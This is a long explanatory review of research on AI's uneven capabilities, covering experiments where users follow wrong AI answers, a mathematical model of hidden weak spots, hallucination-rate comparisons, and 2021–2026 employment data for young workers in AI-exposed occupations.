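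Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different and advises people to build skills that complement AI, including judgement and taste. He makes an exception for a break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. By November, Kapoor and colleagues had made the speed of organisational change one of the founding ideas of a new research group on bottlenecks.

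Reports from companies fit this view. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) writes that executives keep telling him about teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while their companies as a whole have not seen similar gains. He blames this largely on tools designed for one person at a time. When a company gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI, each uses it through a private account, and nobody has worked out how to coordinate what they produce. These are executives' impressions, and the successful teams may have had unusually suitable projects. But the reports match the pattern found in the programmer studies, with large gains in work done directly with AI and much smaller gains further from it.

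The evidence is weaker on how long the delay will last. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its number of code changes, and rebuilt its review process during that time. It was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects, but ten months is far shorter than the decades that earlier computer investments took to pay off. Some delays, such as clinical trials of new drugs, don't depend on a company's willingness to change.

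### Peaks that need no surrounding job

All these arguments depend on AI's output having to pass through other people's work before it has much effect. Some of the tasks AI does best don't require this. A computer can check a mathematical proof as soon as a model writes it, and a hacker using AI doesn't need the victim's organisation to adopt anything.

Weak links can make AI's strongest skills more dangerous. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. Suppose a service needs all ten of its parts to work, and each has a 99% chance of surviving an attack. The service then has about a 90% chance of surviving. If AI helps an attacker cut one part's chance to 50%, the service's chance falls to about 46%, and making the other nine parts invulnerable would raise it only to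 50%.

Morris and colleagues also think that very uneven systems could transform society long before AI is generally capable, though they expect a system to need at least some memory and planning to have much impact. Small teams are another way around slow organisations. Mollick describes teams finishing projects that used to take dozens of people months, without waiting for the legal or marketing department. Three people who can do this inside a company could also leave and compete with it.

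AI research is the most important case for Narayanan's exception. Its bottlenecks are mostly inside a few companies that build the models, and these companies have strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks and can change their procedures quickly. Morris and colleagues note that engineering work has heavily constrained machine-learning research, so models that are good at programming can help with a real bottleneck, even if they remain poor at thinking of new ideas.

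## What happens when users cannot see where a model fails

A company can plan around a model's weak spots only if someone knows where they are. If users knew which tasks a model would get wrong, they could do those themselves and give it the rest, and even a very uneven model would do little harm. Most users don't know, and several experiments have measured the resulting harm.

### The consultants' experiment

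Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 with an experiment involving 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Every consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all of which involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average on the first task improved by 43%, and the others by 17%.

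The rest of the consultants received a business case that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, 19 percentage points more than those with GPT-4. The introduction to prompting didn't help. About 60% of the consultants who received it were right, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 alone.

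The 19 points measure the harm when people rely on a model where it fails, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose the task to make it happen. *Organization Science* did not publish the study until March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). By then GPT-4 was long out of date, and a current model might well solve the brand case. But people may still accept a better model's remaining mistakes, and newer experiments have tested whether they do.

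### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

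Relying on the chatbot was still reasonable on average. If people's accuracy rises linearly with the chatbot's, access helps as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time (31.5 + 39.5 × 0.36 ≈ 45.8). The puzzles are so hard that many people would have answered wrongly without it. The chatbot's mistakes were also unusually hard to catch, because each matched the answer the puzzle was designed to make people think of first.

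PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes two further experiments, and wrong advice lowered accuracy in both. One gave half of its 485 participants a 30-second limit for each puzzle. The other offered half of its 450 participants a 20-cent bonus for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had earned it.

Professionals do better, but they can also be misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing those of CORA, an AI system that looks up and cites medical texts. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study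 had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is far behind the frontier, and Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o with planted errors. These experiments therefore show how people respond to a model's mistakes, but not how many mistakes a current model makes.

### A bridge with uneven spans

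*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why hidden weak spots matter so much. It places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. An AI model has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them. Its estimates are good near a known point and worst halfway between two, but users can't see where the points are.

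He compares this to a bridge on pylons, with spans that alternate between 2 and 8 metres. Short spans are stiff and long ones sag dangerously. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on long spans, so the average span under their feet is:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who insists on an average below 6 metres and relies on the engineer's figure would wrongly conclude that the bridge meets their standard for safety. If a model's known points are scattered completely at random, the effect is larger, and the average interval a user encounters is twice the ordinary average.

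Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of the way on the 4-metre spans, and the average span the walker experiences is still 1.36 times the engineer's average. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. The bridge is still much safer than before, since the average the walker experiences has fallen to 3.4 metres and the cautious walker would now cross.

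Moving the pylons would help too. If the original number of pylons were spaced evenly, 5 metres apart, the experienced average would be 5 and the walker could cross. The unchanging ratio therefore depends on new knowledge arriving in the same pattern as the old. A developer who works on the weakest areas would even out the spans, while one who mostly adds training on tasks that a program can check might make them more uneven.

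### When to rely on a model without seeing its errors

Gans turns the bridge into a rule for adoption. Let λ be the density of known points. If a task lies at distance *d* from one end of an interval of length X, the expected squared error of the model's estimate is:

σ² = d(X − d) / X

This is zero at either end and averages X/6 over the interval. The average interval a user encounters is 2/λ long, so the average error they encounter is 1/(3λ).

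Using the model is worth 1 − σ²/q, on a scale where 1 is the benefit of a perfect answer and 0 is the value of doing without AI. The tolerance *q* is the error at which the two options are equally good. It is high for a draft email and low for a drug dose. A user who can't see the errors has to accept or reject the model as a whole, and should accept it if:

q ≥ 1/(3λ), or equivalently R = 3λq ≥ 1

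If mistakes become twice as costly, *q* halves and the model needs twice the density of knowledge to be worth using.

Now suppose another user can see the expected error on each task and uses the model only where it is below *q*. Gans's formulas give these values per task:

| R | User who cannot see the errors | User who can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (does not use the model) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
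| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At R = 0.5, doubling the model's knowledge doesn't help the first user, because it only brings them to the point of indifference. Knowing where the model is reliable adds 0.18, even though the user then uses the model on only about a third of tasks. At R = 2, doubling the model's knowledge adds 0.25, while knowing its weak spots adds only 0.05. So knowing the weak spots helps most where models are still too unreliable for general use, or where mistakes do a lot of damage. These figures assume that the second user's information is perfect and free.

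### When the common tasks are the hard ones

The inspection paradox also requires people's tasks to fall evenly along the line, but they may not, because pre-training covers common subjects best and people ask about those most. If the walker spent 80% of the time on the short spans, the average span experienced would be 3.2 metres, well below the engineer's average of 5 metres.

But people also turn to AI when they are stuck. Chanda and colleagues point out that physicians are especially likely to consult a system about unfamiliar cases like those in new case reports. Without reference material, GPT-5 was right 77.1% of the time on cases published after its training data ended, compared with 92.7% on established exam questions. The new questions were not multiple choice, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

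Gans (2026) argues more generally, in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation does most are the ones the system handles worst. A benchmark might consist half of contract summaries, on which a model errs 2% of the time, and half of calculations from scanned forms, on which it errs 20% of the time. The model's error rate would be 11% on the benchmark, 3.8% at a law firm where summaries are 90% of the work and forms are the rest, and 18.2% at an insurer where those shares are reversed.

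The benchmark can also understate how much an improvement would help the insurer. Halving the errors on forms cuts the insurer's error rate from 18.2% to 9.2%, but the benchmark's only from 11% to 6%. Gans therefore recommends that organisations look at their own mix of tasks before committing to a system, and that developers publish results by category so customers can reweight them.

Categories help users anticipate errors only if the errors follow those categories. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained small neural networks to make predictions that depended on sorting an intermediate quantity into categories. Their average error was less than a thirtieth of the researchers' standard for success, yet they failed badly on some specially constructed inputs. Their misreadings of the intermediate quantity clustered near the cut-offs between categories. If large models behave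 similarly, their failures are less random than Gans assumes, and a tester who knew the cut-offs could check inputs near them. An ordinary user who didn't know them would see only that one of two nearly identical requests failed.

### Guesses, refusals and citations

In Gans's basic model, users get no warning that an answer is unreliable. Real systems can give one by declining to answer, and leading models differ enormously in how often they do. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. What it calls the hallucination rate is:

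wrong answers / all responses that are not correct, including refusals

In other words, it is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The company's figures from autumn 2026 range from 4% to 59%:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% |
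| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

Many earlier models had higher rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models don't always guess less, though, as the two Astra models show.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still be wrong in a larger share of the answers it gives than a model with a high rate. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and declines one. Its hallucination rate is 90%, because it gave a wrong answer to 9 of the 10 questions it didn't get right, but only 9% of the answers it gives are wrong. Another model gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. Its hallucination rate is 10%, but 13% of its answers are wrong. The second model is much better at declining when it doesn't know, but a user who relied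 on every answer would be slightly safer with the first.

Models guess partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that sometimes declines to answer. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2025) subtracts points for wrong answers and gives zero for declining to answer.

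In the physicians' study, citations were another useful signal of whether CORA was right. It was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most of the physicians rating it found at least one supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. The danger was that physicians often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. In cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

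Those numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, but the explanation they suggest is plausible. A source can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. Gans also considers imperfect signals, but treats their errors as random noise. A source that is on topic but lacks the needed evidence is worse than random noise, because it makes people stop checking an answer they would otherwise have rejected.

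General warnings seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in medical education whose title reports that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. One reason may be that such a warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users find the bad ones.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

Users might learn a model's weak spots from experience. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. They earned 50 cents if it drew the diagram they needed.

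Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, its expected payoff was 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell in the right direction, but by less than a third as much as the payoff. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have expected to do worse than the demonstration.)

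The researchers had predicted that failures on easy diagrams would put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was about a cent and not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unhumanlike tool if its behaviour is predictable.

Language models are much harder to predict than calculators. Mineault and colleagues argue that people's intuitions about how AI skill carries over from one task to another are badly wrong, because models lack some of the mental processes behind human performance. Gans shows that even a sophisticated user learns slowly when tasks differ in many ways, because each experience is informative only about similar tasks. A user who gives up on one kind of task gets no further evidence about it and may not notice when a new model can do it.

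### Who notices an error, and who pays for it

Experts can sometimes recognise a wrong answer on sight, so they are more like the user in Gans's model who can see the errors, while novices have to accept or reject the tool as a whole. Yet the weaker consultants gained most from GPT-4 on the tasks that suited it. The people a model helps most with ordinary work may therefore be the least able to notice where it fails.

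The evidence for an expert advantage is limited. The physicians kept a correct answer despite CORA's wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (65%), while the puzzle solvers rejected wrong advice only 20% of the time. But the physicians had already committed to an answer, and the 65% covers only cases where that answer was correct. Neither study gave experts and novices the same wrong answers. Professional training also did not prevent the consultants' 19-point fall.

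Attitude and ability matter as well as knowledge of the subject. In the main puzzle experiment, people were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short reasoning test. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study in which 77 people answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a model with planted misinformation. Those who relied on the model too much often failed to read the task properly, pasted in whole paragraphs and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them.

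When a user misses an error, someone else often suffers the harm. A patient lives with a wrong diagnosis, and a client loses money by investing in the wrong brand. Gans's rule assumes that users weigh all the harm from mistakes. Suppose instead that a user bears only a tenth of it, and that R is 0.4 when all the harm is counted. Each use of the model then does more harm than good on average, with a total value of 1 − 1/0.4 = −1.5. But the user's own R is ten times as high, at 4, so the model looks well worth using, with a value of 0.75 per task. A perfect warning system would add almost nothing for this user, as the last row of the table of values shows, so they would have little reason to pay for one.

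## Which occupations and workers have been affected so far

If the effects of AI on jobs follow its abilities, then programming, customer support, translation and routine writing should change first, and work that depends on hands or personal relationships, such as cooking, repairs and therapy, should change last. So far, more than three years of employment data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 partly support this prediction. In the United States, fewer young people work in the occupations that suit AI best, but older workers there have mostly kept their jobs.

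### Ranking occupations by exposure

Testing the prediction requires ranking occupations by exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do or already does. The most widely used ranking comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in O\*NET by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. In the version called β, a task scores 1 if the model alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four rated 1, four rated 0.5 and two rated 0, has an exposure of 0.6. Employment studies often use the ratings that GPT-4 produced, which predate agents that can work for hours on their own.

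AI companies can instead count what people do with their models. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines capability ratings with records of Claude's use, giving more weight to automated and work-related use. According to a summary of the paper, Claude covers 75% of programmers' tasks and 67% of data entry workers' tasks, but only about 33% of tasks across all computer and mathematical occupations. About 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, have almost no exposure on this measure, according to Digital Applied (2026).

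Usage records show which task someone did with AI but not the person's occupation, so a manager who writes a small program with Claude adds to the measured exposure of programmers. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 regular Claude users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other tasks.

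The survey also asked people what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the theoretical ratings, but rose with both. The survey over-represents heavy users, which may partly explain why the answers were higher than observed exposure.

Ranking occupations by how well models perform their tasks produces yet another order. The workers' ratings in the MIT study cover only written tasks, which are a small part of some occupations and nearly all of others, so the ratings alone aren't enough to forecast which occupations will lose work first. A forecast based only on them would predict that mechanics lose work before lawyers.

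### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed employment data come from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these data to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares workers of the same age across the groups.

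Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

The number of young people in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% overall, so the data show no sign of general job losses.

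The gap has widened, but by less than a comparison of headline figures suggests. On the simpler measure used now, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a relative decline of 16%, and its August 2025 version reported 13%. Both of those figures adjusted for changes that affected whole firms, so they are not directly comparable with the current ones.

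Employers have mainly reduced hiring rather than laid workers off. The rate at which young workers left or lost jobs fell, and it fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. People at 58 companies that use Claude, interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), also described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic has itself been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. By August, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic is hardly a typical employer, but its experience shows what can happen where AI adoption is unusually deep.

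This pattern makes surveys about lost jobs a poor guide, because graduates who were never hired have no lost job to report. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% credited AI with a promotion.

Freelancers have no employer to keep them on, so AI can affect their work sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform, which found that writing jobs fell 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%.

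### Studies that find little or no effect

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025) found no relation between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI came into wide use. The *International AI Safety Report* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that also found no discernible effect on overall employment. Padilla's *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* (June 2026) reported that, in the first figures from a state tracker, unemployment claims had not risen statewide among workers in highly exposed occupations.

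These results are compatible with the payroll data. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and in 2022 about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among the young workers in those two groups is therefore about 1% of total employment, too small to stand out in national figures.

The most recent challenge is harder to reconcile because it concerns young people directly. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares summer 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment did not rise significantly in 2026, either against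 the previous four years or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

Part of the explanation may be that young people find other work. In the payroll data, the fall in exposed occupations reduced total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 points, but growth in other occupations added back about 4. Someone who hoped to be a programmer but became a shop manager counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's study, but is absent from the ADP study's count of workers in exposed occupations. That person may still earn less or waste part of their training, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure. The household survey also has too few young people in each occupation to detect moderate changes reliably.

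But ADP's clients may not represent the country. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a much larger household survey than the monthly one, the gap was 2.2 points and not statistically significant. The gap was similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The sources differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations lagged slightly in the ADP data but grew much faster in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its responses may explain some of the discrepancy. The 19% figure is therefore better evidence about office work at established firms than about the whole economy.

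*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides some independent support using government records that match employees to employers. In the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it was stable in less exposed industries. Reduced hiring was again the main cause. The records identify industries rather than occupations, so they can't show whether a bank hired fewer analysts or fewer cleaners.

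### Rival explanations for weak hiring

Hiring of young people could be weak for reasons other than AI. The unemployment rate of recent graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to the New York Fed (2026), and only part of that period followed ChatGPT's release. The table shows how the ADP result changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other characteristics of occupations. It uses firms with records going back to 2018 and compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

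| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, so adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the results. The measure of sensitivity is based on the years before 2020 and may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. *You're (not) Hired* used another method and concluded that rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025, but not the sudden drop in hiring.

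Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and their later decline might be a correction for over-hiring. Their advantage over the least exposed occupations grew by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then shrank by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 took exposed occupations below their 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed, which a simple correction would not do. Still, the decline started before ChatGPT, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes this its main objection. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also describes a study in which job postings for exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to be the cause.

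From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct research costs, including software development, in the year they paid them. This tax change made developers more expensive to employ. It would mostly affect technology companies and computer occupations, yet excluding computer occupations leaves the gap nearly unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. These results also count against over-hiring by technology companies as an explanation for the gap.

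Offshoring could account for part of the decline in jobs that can be done remotely, such as programming, but it can't be the whole explanation. Work that can move abroad is usually work that people can do remotely, and young people's employment also grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher among jobs that have to be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist.

Remote work may discourage managers from hiring beginners, whom they would have to train from a distance. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel and two co-authors, 2026) estimates that remote work explains 64% of the increase in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Its supporting evidence includes a Fortune 500 company that hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and resumed hiring them afterwards, except on teams spread over several sites. Adjusting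 for remote work barely narrows the ADP gap, but it greatly weakened the link with AI in another study, which used online professional profiles and job postings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the data. Fairlie and Wu found some relation between graduates' unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work in their occupations.

**Education.** Adjusting for degrees halves the estimate, while the other adjustments in the table change it little. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, this adjustment removes a separate cause, and at most half of the original estimate is due to AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't distinguish these explanations, though among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment also fell in those most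 exposed to AI.

A general slump in hiring could also hit exposed occupations hardest, even if AI had no effect. Many of these occupations require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze quickly reduces the number of workers aged 22 to 25. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises this objection to several studies. A slump probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds, though that sample is smaller.

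Estimates of each cause's share can't be added together because they concern different groups, periods and outcomes. Remote work supposedly explains 64% of one increase in unemployment, and interest rates up to a quarter of a fall in employment. According to Higher Ed Dive, two economists attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to employers' growing demand for AI skills. The suspected causes also overlap, since AI can often help with jobs that people can do on a laptop.

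Comparing workers within the same firm in the same month excludes shocks that affect all its employees equally, such as changes in interest rates, taxes or sales. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this, young people's employment in exposed occupations still tended to fall. However, the estimates varied with the sample, and improvements in data processing changed them more than the results of the simple comparison. This method also can't exclude changes specific to one occupation, such as a firm moving its bookkeeping abroad. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't might help, but ADP's records are anonymous, and early adopters differ from other firms in many ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. AI very likely caused some of it, because the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and is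 concentrated where people use AI to automate work.

### Differences by age, education, sex and region

Anthropic classifies use of Claude as automation when a person hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation when the person and Claude work on it together. The last two columns of the table show how employment growth changed with each additional standard deviation of automation or augmentation in an occupation, holding total use constant.

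| Age | Most exposed versus least exposed occupations | Automated use | Collaborative use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

All figures are percentage points. In the first column, only the youngest group's figure is clearly different from zero. The association with automated use weakens steadily with age, while collaborative use is associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

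Experience seems to matter because it gives people knowledge that nobody has written down. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formally taught knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that depend on knowledge learned on the job. In Anthropic's survey, people with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates of the share of their work AI could do that were about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year. They often mentioned judgement, context and managing people. Experience protects workers less in occupations where few people have degrees, since the effect of exposure to AI in those occupations extends up to age 30.

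So far, age has mattered more than exposure to AI in determining which workers lose out, and the most exposed workers have not been the most affected. Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), a summary of Massenkoff and McCrory's report, describes workers in the most exposed occupations as more likely to be older, female, educated and well paid.

Women of every age work in more exposed occupations than men, and young women's employment has declined more steeply on average than young men's. Within the most exposed occupations, men are more likely than women to hold technical jobs such as software development. In Anthropic's survey, women's use of Claude was 7.3 percentage points less automated than that of men in similar occupations, but women made up only 12% of the sample. A woman's own use of Claude also has little bearing on whether an employer automates the job she hoped to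 get.

Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. When states are compared by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce, it fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the highest use. This is consistent with AI adoption reducing employment, but those states may also have more technology companies and remote jobs.

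### Pay differences within an occupation

Experiments suggest that AI helps the least skilled workers most, so it should narrow pay differences between colleagues. GPT-4 improved the work of weaker consultants much more than that of stronger ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a similar result for an AI assistant that appears to pass on the best workers' habits to novices.

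ADP payroll records show little sign so far that pay gaps are narrowing. Starting pay for young people has no clear relation to exposure to AI, while starting pay for older recruits rose modestly faster in exposed occupations, which would widen the gap if it continued. The records omit bonuses and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs. They also cover only people with jobs. If a firm stops hiring juniors at $60,000 and keeps its seniors at $120,000, pay inside the firm becomes more equal, but the people it would have hired are worse off.

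AI may be widening pay differences between occupations. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with heavy Claude use, and no effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and not significant for top earners. The ADP result was almost the reverse, in that employment changed and pay barely did. The Census study found slightly slower earnings growth for young workers in exposed industries, which puts it between the other two. Because these results differ so much, it is not yet clear whether AI has made pay more or less equal.

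### Ability, adoption or the structure of jobs?

Young people's employment has held up in occupations where AI can do little of the work, and the declines are concentrated where it can do much of it. But AI's ability to do the work only partly predicts whether employment falls. Young workers' employment rose in about 30% of the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with about 60% of the least exposed fifth.

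How people use AI predicts young people's employment better than how much they use it. Total use has no clear relation to their employment once automated use is taken into account. But adoption can't explain the difference between age groups in the same occupation, because a 24-year-old and a 45-year-old at the same firm can use the same models. The most likely reason is that beginners do more of the self-contained, checkable work that AI handles well than their experienced colleagues do.

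Customer support fits the prediction. Massenkoff and McCrory rank it among the occupations most exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young people's employment in it has fallen substantially. A company can often hand a single enquiry to AI without changing how it deals with the others.

Radiologists are in such short supply that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month, Chicago Booth Review reports. AI's ability to read scans and its adoption in radiology would both predict a decline in jobs, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work.

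## Effects on science, security, education and language communities

In radiology and many other fields, AI does the central task well, but other steps limit how fast the work gets done. The slow step differs across science, security, education and the world's languages, and so do the people who lose out because of it.

### Mathematics and medicine

In autumn 2026 AI settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported. On 26 October the company released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a basic kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. But the model behind the 722 manuscripts had tried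 about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, with no reported progress on about nine out of ten.

These results spread quickly because checking a proof takes no laboratory, permit or patient. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a machine-checkable proof, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

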